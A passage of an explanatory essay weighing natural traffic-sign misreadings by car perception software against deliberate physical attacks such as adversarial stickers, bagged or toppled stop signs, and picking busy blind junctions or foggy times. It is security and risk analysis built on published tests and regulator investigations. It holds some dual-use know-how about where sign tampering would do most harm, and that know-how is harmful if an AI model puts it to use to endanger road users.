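# Natural misreadings and deliberate attacks as models of risk in vehicle perception

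## Two ways to estimate the risk of a misread sign

Traffic sign recognition software finds road signs in a car's camera images and works out what they mean. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence of it for at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. Similar software reads traffic lights and lane markings. All these systems make mistakes, such as missing a speed limit sign behind a branch or mistaking a stop sign in an advertisement for a real one. Since at least 2017, researchers have also shown that people can cause such mistakes on purpose, for example by putting stickers on a sign.

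People disagree about how much deliberate attacks add to the risk from accidental misreadings. One view is that a car that already misreads many signs has to cope with those errors anyway, so a few more caused by vandals change little. The opposing view is that an attacker chooses the time, place and target, and can make many vehicles fail together. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because averaging over ordinary driving and searching for the worst possible case are different calculations, which can produce very different risk estimates for the same car.

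### From the camera to the road

A deep neural network, a program trained on many labelled pictures, searches each camera frame for signs, marks their positions and assigns each one a type. Other software then decides what to show and when. In the production cars that Wang and colleagues examined, a new speed limit appeared on the dashboard only when the car was halfway past the sign, which fits where the limit starts to apply. A stop sign has to appear earlier, while the driver can still brake. The researchers therefore judge success once per sign, by whether the display is right when the driver needs it. This suggests comparing error rates per sign encounter, meaning one vehicle passing one sign. Lane markings fit this unit less well because a car follows them continuously. The nearest equivalent is one vehicle driving along one worn or altered stretch.

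The effect of a misread sign depends on who is driving. In many cars the software only informs the driver. The most common case is intelligent speed assistance, which the European Union has required in every new car since 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) distinguishes the applicable speed limit, which the law sets for the road, from the perceived speed limit, which the system obtains from signs, electronic maps or both. The car displays the perceived limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or tries to hold the speed down. At a steady speed, one permitted kind of warning adds a sound or a vibration after three seconds at 130% of the perceived limit, or after six seconds just above that limit. Most cars only warn, according to The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?*, and a driver can override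 systems that act on the accelerator by pressing the pedal harder.

A speed-warning system can misread a limit as too high or too low. If it reads a 30 km/h limit as 50, it doesn't warn a driver going 45. If it reads a 50 limit as 30, it warns a driver going 45, who is within the limit. In both cases the driver can still look at the sign.

Under supervised driver assistance, a misreading can change how the car moves. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of instructions for the Model S, describes a feature that detects lights and stop signs using the forward cameras and map data. It displays a red line where the car will stop, and brakes for it. If no red line appears, the car does not slow down. If the software detects a sign that is not there, the car may slow unexpectedly. Lane perception similarly affects steering through Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, according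 to Tesla's *About Self-Driving*. The driver remains responsible throughout. A UN regulation on driver control assistance systems is based on the same principle, that these systems assist but "do not completely take over the driving task".

A recent test shows how a car can speed because it applies the wrong limit. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km in July with Tesla's supervised system. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h segments around Brussels and averaged 44 km/h there. Its screen showed that it had recognised the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50. The error therefore seems to have occurred after the signs were recognised, in the step that determines which limit applies.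 The test was short and comes from an advocacy group, and in September Tesla released its own study, which found that its cars match the speed of surrounding traffic. The Flemish transport ministry responded that the driver "remains 100% responsible".

A driverless car has no such person to fall back on. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) places systems that perform the complete driving task at Levels 3 to 5 and leaves systems that only give warnings outside its scale. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, tells its passengers that they need not know how to drive, so other equipment has to catch the camera's errors. The cameras still interpret road signs and the colours of traffic lights (Waymo, 2026), but the car also carries a map, made in advance, with speed limits, lane lines and the positions of traffic signals. Waymo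 (2020) adds that the map shows which vehicles at a junction face a stop sign. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can help to show that an apparent stop sign is a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus (Waymo, 2021). These descriptions, which are the company's own, suggest that other equipment will often catch a single misreading by the camera, though the map cannot show the current colour of a light or a sign put up since the map was made.

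### Misreadings, attacks and interference

A natural misreading occurs when a vehicle misses a sign, light or lane marking, detects one that isn't there, or classifies one wrongly, and nobody intended to cause the error. The Brussels case is borderline because the car classified the sign correctly but still showed the wrong limit. Road tests that score only the display will count such cases as misreadings.

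In an attack, someone deliberately changes the scene to make a vehicle's perception fail, without touching the vehicle. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, which caused a classifier, a program that names the object in a picture, to label it a Speed Limit 45 sign.

Crude interference is deliberate tampering that needs no knowledge of machine learning, such as removing a sign, covering it with a bag or knocking it over. It overlaps with attack when, for example, someone bags a stop sign so that driverless cars will run through the junction. Stealing the sign for a bedroom wall is interference but not attack, even if a vehicle then fails to stop, because the thief did not intend to affect a car's perception.

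Attacks also differ in whether they hide a real sign from the system or make it detect one that is not there. Wang and colleagues associate hiding attacks with sticker patches on a genuine sign and appearing attacks with printed posters of a whole sign. If a stop sign is hidden, the car can enter a junction without slowing and may meet crossing traffic. A phantom stop sign makes the car brake where the driver behind does not expect it. The stop sign that is misread as a speed limit combines both effects, since a false instruction replaces the real one.

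### The average scene and the worst scene

The usual way to grade a recognition system is to show it many scenes and count how often it is right:

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of scenes, xᵢ is the i-th scene, yᵢ is the true meaning of the sign in it, and f(xᵢ) is the system's answer. The bracket 1[…] is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so accuracy is the share of scenes that the system reads correctly. If the scenes resemble those a car normally meets, one minus the accuracy estimates the chance of a natural misreading in the next scene.

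The result depends on which scenes are counted and on what counts as one scene. The European regulation requires a car to show the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance driven, and over at least 80% on each of three types of road. This applies to signs that are not significantly damaged or hidden, in weather that leaves them visible, and the result must not depend on "an extreme route choice". Counting by distance also gives more weight to long stretches where the limit stays the same. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles and scored them both by distance and by limit changes. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that an MG ZS displayed the right limit over 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best of the three, a BMW i5, scored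 98.39% and 90.3%. Counting by limit changes is better for a comparison with attacks, since an attacker targets individual signs.

An average also doesn't show where the errors occur. A car that misreads one sign in a hundred is 99% accurate whether its errors are spread randomly across signs or always occur at the same sign outside a school.

The second model drops the average and looks for the worst case within stated limits:

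worst case at x = max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y)

The symbol δ stands for a change to the scene x, and Δ for the set of changes the attacker can make. The loss L is a number that grows as the system's answer moves away from the truth y. The formula gives the loss under the allowed change that makes the system most wrong about this scene.

The worst-case estimate depends on which changes Δ includes. Many studies of digital images allow any change to the pixels below a certain size, a limit that has no clear meaning on a street. Eykholt and colleagues set physical limits instead. Their stickers had to stay on the surface of the sign, use colours that a printer can produce, and look like ordinary graffiti. Because a car's view changes as it approaches, they also searched for one pattern that works across many distances and angles, so their worst case includes an average over those views.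 If Δ includes covering the sign with a bag, an attacker doesn't need to search for a pattern. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised this among other objections to the whole line of work in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

Researchers also usually can't find the true maximum. They approximate it with a search, and a search that finds no failure may have been too weak. Reported robustness therefore tends to be higher than actual robustness.

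The figure that most papers publish, often under the name of robust accuracy, mixes the two models:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ + δᵢ*) = yᵢ]

where δᵢ* is the worst change that the search found for scene i. The change is the attacker's choice, but chance still picks the scene. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such a figure is an expectation over ordinary data, "not a worst case guarantee". Suppose that a system has a robust accuracy of 60% on a thousand signs. For 400 of them, then, the search found some allowed change that causes an error. A person who must work with whatever sign comes up succeeds 40% of the time. A person who can test the system beforehand and is free to choose among the signs needs only one of the 400, and can expect to succeed nearly every time. To describe that person the maximum has to run over the scenes x as well as the changes δ. Someone with a grudge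 against one particular junction falls in between, with no choice of sign and a free hand in what to do to it.

### The risk equation

None of these figures is a risk yet, because none includes how often a situation arises or what follows from the error. For a given fleet over a given period, both can go into one equation:

expected harm = N × p × h + A × s × g

- N is the number of ordinary sign encounters.
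- p is the natural misreading rate, the share of those encounters in which the car gets the sign wrong.
- h is the harm given a natural misreading, measured as the probability that it leads to a crash or injury.
- A is the number of encounters with an attacked sign.
- s is the attack's success rate in those encounters.
- g is the harm given a successful attack, on the same scale as h.

The harm terms h and g each combine several probabilities. An error causes harm only if it reaches the display or the controls, no driver or other sensor corrects it in time, and, usually, another road user is in the way. A warning system, a supervised car and a driverless car can therefore have the same p but very different values of h.

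Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has a million ordinary encounters with p at 0.1, close to the BMW's rate at changes of limit, and 100 encounters with an attacked sign where the attack always works. The fleet then makes 100,000 natural errors and 100 errors caused by attacks. The two terms are equal only if a successful attack is a thousand times as likely to hurt someone as a natural misreading. That ratio may seem far too high if the attack only makes a speed limit wrong by 10 km/h on an empty road. It is more plausible if most natural errors are that minor and the attacker has hidden a stop sign at a busy crossing.

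Ordinary driving tests can supply N and p, and with more effort crash data might give some idea of h. The dispute is about A, s and g. Nobody can confidently estimate A from past traffic, since it depends on what people decide to do. The success rate s depends on both the attack and the system attacked, so a rate measured on one system may not hold for another. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues caused the intended error in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But Shepherd reports in *Three Paper Thursday* that another team ran the same group's altered signs through two widely available detectors and recorded no successes. The 84.8% is also a share of frames, which is different from a share of sign encounters.

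Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, proposed a related weighting in a dissenting passage of their paper. He suggested estimating how often an attacker will be present and choosing the system that performs best on that mix of attacked and ordinary inputs. In his example, a particular image classifier hardened against attack was worth using, despite its additional errors on ordinary images, only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time. On the road, that would mean vandalism at about one sign encounter in fourteen, which is a high rate. But his calculation treats every error as equally serious, and the break-even share falls if g exceeds h.

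Whether the two terms can simply be added is also disputed. Arithmetically they can, if each encounter is counted in only one of them, because expected values add even when the events depend on each other. The sum is still easy to misuse, because the second term can overstate the extra harm that attacks cause. The car might have misread some of the attacked signs anyway, so the extra harm is A × (s × g − p₀ × h₀), where p₀ and h₀ are the natural values at those same signs. The quantities may also be linked. A change in training that lowers s can raise p, and an attacker may look for the places where p₀ is already high. The expected value is also the same whether a hundred crashes are spread over ten years or happen in one evening.

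## The argument that attacks add little to existing errors

In the risk equation, attacks add little if natural misreadings far outnumber those that attackers cause and both do about the same harm. Tests and investigations from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how common natural misreadings are. They show that cars often get speed limits wrong, but they contain much less about stop signs, the usual example in research on attacks.

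### Measured error rates

Thatcham's scores by limit change come closest to a rate per sign encounter. The engineers counted an error if the car showed the wrong new limit or missed the change, but ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The third car in the test, a Tesla Model Y, scored between the BMW and the MG. Auto Express reports that it was right at 82.6% of the changes and over nearly 98% of the distance. Thatcham considers the three systems representative of 10% of those in new cars, so the rest may do better or worse.

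Other organisations count different things. In *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), AAA, an American motoring organisation, counted the miles between notable events when cars controlled their own steering and speed in heavy traffic. Its main findings don't concern sign reading, but they include inadequate lane centring, which a misread lane marking can cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, collects reports of individual incidents. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) records that the agency began investigating Tesla's supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in October 2025 because of owners' complaints, crash reports and media coverage. It was then reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025).

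| Error | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missed speed limit, three cars | Changes of limit | 9.7% (BMW), 17.4% (Tesla), 25.7% (MG) |
| Wrong speed limit on display, same cars | Distance driven | 1.61% (BMW), about 2% (Tesla), 8.7% (MG) |
| Wrong speed limit that European approval permits | Distance driven, readable signs only | Up to 10% overall |
| Inadequate lane centring in heavy traffic | Miles driven | Once every 11.3 miles |
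| Traffic violations with FSD switched on | None (2,882,566 vehicles under investigation) | 58 reports |

Converting between these figures requires facts about the roads, such as how often the speed limit changes. The BMW's error rate of 9.7% per limit change amounts to one error in about 21 miles if the limit changes every two miles, but one in about 5 miles if it changes every half mile. Rates per frame, which are common in research on attacks, are even harder to convert because a camera takes many pictures of a sign during one approach, and the software can get several of them wrong while the car still displays the right limit.

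NHTSA's count can't be converted into an error rate because it has no usable denominator. Dividing the 58 reports by the number of vehicles gives about two per 100,000, but that figure depends on how many owners use FSD, how many lights and signs they pass with it switched on, and how many of them report a problem. The reports also mix perception errors with errors in later decisions. The car news site InsideEVs describes a group of 19 in which a car failed to remain stopped at a red light, failed to stop fully, or failed to detect and display the signal correctly. Only the last of these is clearly a misreading.

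Even Thatcham's figures aren't error rates for cameras. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, notes that the hybrid version of the MG ZS combines speed limits from a map with what the camera sees. An old map can therefore produce a wrong limit even when the correct sign is clearly visible, and a correct map can make up for a sign the camera missed. The Tesla struggled with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map data was poorer. The cameras' own misreading rates could be higher or lower than the published figures.

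Within one test, though, the scores by distance and by limit change together give a rough idea of how long errors last. Let e be the share of limit changes that the car gets wrong, and d the share of the distance over which it displays a wrong limit. If every wrong display starts at a limit change, then

d / e = (average distance an error lasts) / (average distance between limit changes)

For the MG, 8.7% divided by 25.7% is about a third, and for the BMW the result is about a sixth. Either the errors fell mostly on short stretches of road, or the cars often corrected themselves before the next change, for example at a repeated sign. Quick correction makes a wrong speed warning less harmful, but it doesn't help much at a stop sign, because the car reaches the junction before it passes another sign.

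The European approval standard sets a minimum and doesn't measure how well cars actually perform. The European Commission's regulation excludes bad weather and signs that are hidden, damaged, vandalised or not clearly visible to the car for at least one second. These exclusions remove many ordinary causes of misreadings. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page from an owner's manual, warns of dirty signs, bad weather, shadows, signs placed between a main road and its exit, and signs attached to other vehicles. A car that just passes the approval test may therefore show a wrong limit over more than 10% of the distance in ordinary use. Because the standard excludes vandalised signs, a pass also doesn't show how the car handles signs with stickers or bags on them.

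So there is good evidence that natural misreadings of speed limits are common, at least in the cars that Thatcham tested. None of these measurements gives a rate per encounter for stop signs or traffic lights.

### The knocked-over sign

People drew conclusions from natural errors soon after the first attacks on road signs. Schneier (2017) described the sticker experiments of Eykholt's team in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, a post on his computer security blog. One reader replied that all drivers, human or computer, have to cope when someone removes a sign. If a car can do that without crashing, the reader argued, it shouldn't crash because of a subtle alteration either.

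Gilmer and colleagues made the argument in full a year later. They considered an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Stop sign detection is never perfect, so a car will misread some ordinary stop signs.
2. Perfect detection wouldn't be enough. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the stop sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them.
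3. Designers therefore have to build control systems that keep the car safe when it misreads a stop sign or when there isn't one.
4. The attacker has no need to disguise the change. A bag over the sign will do, or a picture of another sign, or a push that knocks it over.
5. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always defeats the recognition software, in any light and from any angle.

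A subtle sticker attack takes more skill and effort than knocking over a sign, and it may fail on a car whose software the attacker has never tested. Lu and colleagues also argued that altered signs stop fooling a car as it moves. A defence against slight changes to a sign would not stop an attacker from knocking it over. The control system in step 3 protects the car from a knocked-over sign, and the car needs that system anyway.

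The claim that knocking a stop sign over always works applies to the recognition software, but the car may have other information. A map like Waymo's would still contain the sign after it fell. Strictly speaking, the software is also correct to find no stop sign, since none faces the road. Gilmer and colleagues conclude from this that if an attacker can succeed without making the software mislabel anything, experiments that count wrong labels may miss something important about the system's security.

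The paper also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker does even less, changing nothing and hoping that the system will misread an ordinary input. On a road, this would mean waiting beside a normal stop sign until a car misses it. Every defence that the researchers surveyed was vulnerable to this attack, because each still made some errors on ordinary test images, and many of the defences increased those errors. The researchers doubted that anyone should want a stop sign classifier that is better at resisting imperceptible changes but worse at reading unaltered signs.

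Gilmer and colleagues examined more than fifty papers on defences whose rules allow only small pixel changes to a randomly chosen image. They found no real case in which an attacker needs an undetectable change, and concluded that such rules "currently lack a strong security motivation". This conclusion is narrower than the claim that attacks add little risk. Gilmer and colleagues also discuss spammers, malware writers and people who illegally stream boxing matches, all of whom already try to get past automated filters, and they ask researchers to study attackers like these, with realistic goals and methods. They concede that a less noticeable change can have advantages, such as lasting longer before anyone finds it.

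The knocked-over sign shows that a subtle attack gives an attacker little that crude interference doesn't. Both are deliberate acts, so the example can't show that deliberate acts are rare or mild compared with natural misreadings. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because almost anyone can attack a sign crudely. Extending Gilmer and colleagues' argument to the claim that attacks add little to existing errors would require estimates of how many encounters attackers affect and how much harm follows.

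### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 million ordinary sign encounters in some period. Cars misread 1% of the signs, and one misreading in a million leads to a crash or injury. Then:

- natural misreadings: N × p = 1,000 million × 0.01 = 10 million
- harm from them: N × p × h = 10 million × 0.000001 = 10 crashes or injuries

Suppose also that cars pass altered signs 1,000 times in the same period, and that the alteration works in 10% of these encounters:

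- misreadings from attacks: A × s = 1,000 × 0.1 = 100

Attacks then add 0.001% to the number of misreadings. If each attack does as much harm as a natural misreading (g = h), the expected number of crashes or injuries rises from 10 to 10.0001.

Attacks still cause a small share of misreadings even if the numbers change considerably. If every attack works, attacks add 0.01% to natural misreadings. If cars misread 10% of signs, the original attacks add only 0.0001%. Attacks that work 10% of the time would match natural misreadings only if cars passed altered signs 100 million times, or once for every ten ordinary encounters. However, 1,000 attacked encounters is a small number, since one altered sign would produce that many in a day on a road that a thousand of these cars use daily.

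The example also shows why Gilmer and colleagues worried about defences that increase ordinary errors. Cutting the natural misreading rate from 1% to 0.99% would prevent 100,000 misreadings, a thousand times as many as the attacks cause. A defence that stopped every attack would still increase the total number of misreadings if it raised the natural rate by more than 0.00001 percentage points. An engineer who accepted these numbers and considered all misreadings equally harmful would spend almost nothing on defending against attacks.

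The argument depends heavily on that second belief, since an attacker who can choose more dangerous encounters will make g larger than h. Of the numbers for natural misreadings, h is the least certain, and it depends on whether cars and drivers actually recover from misreadings.

### Whether cars survive a misread sign

Step 3 of the argument describes what designers have to do, but they may not have done it. The reason most misreadings end harmlessly may also have little to do with design.

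Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, model the events that lead to a crash separately. Their model covers situations that require braking, such as a car slowing down ahead, but not signs. In the model, a crash can only happen if there is a hazard on the road, which the automated car may detect in time, detect late or overlook. An overlooked hazard is likely to cause a crash, but some disappear without any response, for example because the car ahead speeds up again. Other hazards cause a crash even though the car detects them, as when another vehicle cuts in too close.

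The same separation helps with stop signs. Missing the sign isn't yet a hazard, but a vehicle crossing the junction is. For crashes with crossing traffic, the harm given a misreading is roughly

h = P(crossing vehicle) × P(no timely braking | crossing vehicle) × P(crash | no timely braking)

where each probability applies to cases in which the car has missed the sign. As an invented example, suppose that a crossing vehicle is present one time in 100, the car fails to brake for it one time in 100, and half of these failures end in a crash. Then h is 50 in a million.

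A low h can come from either of the first two factors. One car may miss the sign but reliably see crossing traffic and stop for it. Another may drive straight through unharmed because the junction is usually empty. Both can have the same h over a year of ordinary driving. Only the car that brakes for traffic has the kind of control system that Gilmer and colleagues had in mind, and only its h would stay low if someone altered a sign at a busy junction. Whether surviving natural misreadings is evidence that cars will survive attacks therefore depends on whether they survive by responding to traffic or because there is usually none.

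Road tests can't establish how low h is. If n independent misreadings cause no harm, we can be 95% confident only that h is below about 3/n. To support the value of one in a million, a tester would need about three million harmless misreadings, which at the MG's error rate means nearly 12 million changes of speed limit. Thatcham's three cars covered a little over 4,500 miles, far too few to encounter that many changes.

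In the American investigation, NHTSA found six crash reports in which a Tesla using FSD approached a red light, continued into the junction and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries, and in at least some of the incidents the car had first come to a complete stop, according to Captive International's *Red light for Tesla as US regulators start autonomous vehicle investigation*. A car that stops and then sets off on red may have misread the light, or it may have read it correctly and chosen the wrong manoeuvre. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA said it would assess how accurately FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings and how appropriately it responds to them. Whatever the cause, the rest of the system failed to prevent a collision in these six cases. They don't show how often that happens, because nobody has published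 the number of misread lights that ended without a crash.

All three of the cars Thatcham tested sometimes displayed speed limits that don't exist in the United Kingdom (5, 10, 15 and 100 mph). Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that such readings can cause harsh braking or acceleration when the speed limit system is linked to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed automatically. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out limits that a country doesn't use. These cars lacked an effective filter, which is evidence against the assumption that designers have already dealt with misreadings. Such a filter would also be of limited use against an attack. It would remove a reading of 100 mph, but the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues produced a reading of 45 mph, an ordinary limit in the United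 States.

Some safeguards work on natural errors. A Tesla driver among Schneier's readers described a 45 mph sign that ice had made unreadable after a winter storm. The car's display still changed at the right place, which he attributed to the cars' shared record of sign positions. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a map can compensate for a missed sign.

Gilmer and colleagues were writing about self-driving cars, but the FSD cases involve supervised ones, and there is less evidence on cars without a driver. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, no crashes and a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition, and the cause of the alleged speeding is unknown. If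 the allegation is true, these cars count as having survived their errors because h includes only crashes and injuries, but that does not prove that they handle school zones safely.

### What a supervising driver catches

In a supervised car, the driver is supposed to catch the software's errors. AAA's results suggest that drivers often can. They had to intervene in 85% of the notable events, including 179 of the 199 times the system responded inadequately to another vehicle cutting in. But these drivers presumably expected problems because they were taking part in a test. They were also moving slowly. An event every 3.2 miles or 9.1 minutes implies an average speed of about 21 mph, which gave them more time to react than they would have on a fast road.

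Frequent errors may help keep drivers alert. A driver who has to intervene every nine minutes may have more reason to watch the road than one whose car has made no mistake for a month. If so, p and h are linked, and reducing the natural misreading rate would reduce harm by less than the equation suggests. Fewer errors could also leave drivers less prepared for an attack.

*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that many drivers in crashes told regulators their cars gave no warning before behaving erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Many misreadings would produce no warning, because software that assigns the wrong meaning to a sign with high confidence detects no fault and so triggers no alert.

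Warnings can fail even when the cause is visible. In another investigation, NHTSA reviewed crashes in which FSD was operating in glare, airborne dust or similar conditions. It found that the system either did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026. The investigation began in 2024 after a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian, and it now covers more than 3.2 million vehicles, according to the CarComplaints article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. These crashes weren't about signs, but a driver who relies on an alert will have the same problem when the car misses a red light in low sun.

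Neither source gives the share of misreadings that ordinary drivers catch. AAA's figure may be unusually high because it comes from a test. NHTSA's crash reports cover cases in which the driver didn't prevent a collision, and usually omit those in which the driver braked in time. The true share probably lies between what the two sources suggest, and it must vary with speed and the type of error.

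Natural errors in speed warnings can do harm that h leaves out. Al-Ani told Auto Express that wrong limits are the reason people turn the system off. The regulation requires it to come back on each time the car starts, but a driver can switch it off again and lose the correct warnings too. If speed warnings prevent crashes, then some crashes result from earlier misreadings that were harmless in themselves. This strengthens the case for working on natural errors first, since a few altered signs are unlikely to make drivers across a country give up on the system.

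### Whether to count misreadings

The invented example wrongly treats 10 million natural misreadings as interchangeable. Thatcham's engineers noticed differences even among misread speed limits. The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much further from the right number. The BMW made fewer errors, but that alone doesn't make it safer.

A better estimate would add up the harm for each type of sign k:

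natural harm = Σ Nₖ × pₖ × hₖ

Suppose that 9.99 million of the 10 million misreadings are minor errors about speed limits, each with a one in 100 million chance of causing harm. The other 10,000 are missed stop signs, each with a one in 1,000 chance. The speed limit errors then cause about 0.1 crashes or injuries, and the missed stop signs cause 10. The total is almost the same as before, but 0.1% of the misreadings now account for about 99% of the harm. Someone who wants to know how much an attack on a stop sign adds should therefore compare it with the 10,000 missed stop signs, not with all 10 million misreadings. However, the good data Thatcham has supplied are for speed limits.

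Goodfellow objected to counting errors on other grounds, in the dissenting passage of his paper with Gilmer. His co-authors thought that a classifier that makes mistakes on a larger share of all possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that this share is mostly irrelevant. He argued that how often errors come up matters in ordinary use, while security depends on whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it, and whether different models share it.

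His example was the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack on image classifiers. It changes each pixel by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction increases the model's loss. This produces a single altered image for each original, and there are so many possible images that random variation would practically never produce that one. Yet most undefended models misclassify it with very high probability. This error adds almost nothing to p, but the attack's success rate s can be close to 1. The method changes pixels directly, so it wouldn't work on a street in this form, but it shows that a count of natural errors can miss a weakness completely.

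Natural errors can also be repeatable. According to Captive International, NHTSA learned from police and transport officials in Maryland that several of the red-light incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, which the agency took as a sign that the problem might be repeatable. Such an intersection would suit the attacker in the test set attack, who needs only a place where cars already fail. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. A cluster of natural errors can therefore help an attacker until the manufacturer learns about it, but reports from ordinary drivers can alert the manufacturer before anyone exploits the errors.

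## What choosing the time, place and target changes

In the invented example, g and h were both one in a million, so the 100 misreadings caused by attacks added almost nothing to the 10 crashes or injuries from natural misreadings. If g is 10% instead, those 100 misreadings add another 10 crashes or injuries.

People who take attacks seriously reply that g could well be much higher than h. Natural misreadings happen wherever a sign is dirty, hidden or badly lit, and most of them do no harm. An attacker can look for the sign that is most dangerous to miss and wait for a dangerous moment to hide it.

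A g of 10% is 100,000 times the average chance of harm from a natural misreading, and most of that factor comes from the type of sign. In the breakdown by type, a missed stop sign had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, a thousand times the average for all signs. A vandal who altered stop signs at random and caused 100 misreadings would add 0.1 crashes or injuries, or 1% of the natural total. To raise g to 10%, the attacker would have to choose stop signs where a misreading is 100 times as likely to cause harm as at the average stop sign.

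### Choosing the place

For a crash with crossing traffic, the harm given a missed stop sign is the product of three probabilities. These invented values show how much it can vary between junctions:

| | Empty crossroads | Busy blind junction |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is crossing | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| The car doesn't brake for it in time | 1 in 100 | 2 in 5 |
| A crash follows | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
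| Harm given a missed sign | 5 in a million | 1 in 10 |

The same misreading is 20,000 times as dangerous at the second junction. An attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning to find such a place, since anyone who watches a junction for an hour can see how much traffic crosses and how late it comes into view. A blind junction also weakens several safeguards at once, because a wall that hides crossing traffic from the camera hides it from lidar and from a supervising driver too. However, highway authorities tend to put traffic lights or roundabouts at junctions that are both busy and blind, so there may be few stop signs where g is as high as 10%.

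A crash may also end the attack. With g at 10%, it takes ten misreadings on average to produce one crash, and the police may then notice the problem with the sign. If someone repairs it, that sign causes about one crash, however many cars pass later. The 10 crashes in the example would then require about ten well-chosen signs, each lasting about 100 encounters. The product A × s × g does not account for this because it treats the number of attacked encounters as independent of the harm they do.

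### Choosing the time

Some times are more dangerous because of who is on the road. A car that misreads the speed limit outside a school is more likely to meet children at half past eight in the morning than at midnight. Other times are more dangerous because the car needs more distance to stop, such as when the road is wet. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that at 30 mph a driver with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet asphalt.

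Fog, darkness and glare can also impair perception itself. Vassilev's team, from the US standards agency NIST, used a driving simulator to test how these conditions affect detection of an altered stop sign. A simulated car approached the sign at a constant 30 mph while five object detection models processed its camera images. Each model produced a confidence score from 0 to 1 that the image contained a stop sign. The researchers set scores below 0.20 to zero and averaged the five. They considered an approach safe only if the average reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed above 0.75 afterwards.

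The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Fog and the height of the sun had the largest effects among the weather and light settings. Another 1,056 scenarios used more extreme conditions and more kinds of obstruction, including a stop sign with changed contrast, texture and colour. The researchers describe a few runs in detail:

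| Stop sign | Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Clear, high sun | Above 0.75 |
| Altered | Clear, high sun | About 0.40 |
| Altered | Clear, low sun ahead | About 0.40 |
| Altered | Dense fog (71%), low sun | About 0.02 |
| Unaltered, partly behind a tree | Fog (57%), heavy rain, full cloud, low sun | About 0.70 |

The alteration alone made the approach unsafe by this standard. A low sun ahead of the car made no difference at the stopping distance, but this run is hard to interpret because its simulated sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, a setting the researchers describe as glare in this case and as night elsewhere. In dense fog and low sun, confidence in the altered sign fell almost to zero and reached 0.75 only when the car was 11 or 12 metres away.

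Vassilev and colleagues describe no run with the same fog and an unaltered sign, so their results don't show whether fog and the alteration make each other worse. The run with the tree comes closest. Confidence in that sign was about 0.70 despite the rain and fog, which suggests that the alteration contributed to the near-total failure in the other run, but the fog by the tree was also thinner. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator's weather is simplified and that its images lack the motion blur of a real camera at speed. Their tests with a real car used an ordinary stop sign with a person standing in front of it. An attacker might well gain from fog, but the study doesn't measure how much.

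If there is such a combined effect, the two halves of the risk equation can't be measured separately and then added. Suppose that a car misreads a certain stop sign 1% of the time in clear weather and 5% of the time in fog, and that altering the sign raises the clear-weather figure to 10%. If the effects of fog and alteration simply added up, the car would misread the altered sign in fog 14% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 60%. Ordinary road tests would miss the additional 46 percentage points because nobody has altered the signs, and tests of attacks in good weather would miss them because there is no fog. The equation then needs a separate term for each condition w:

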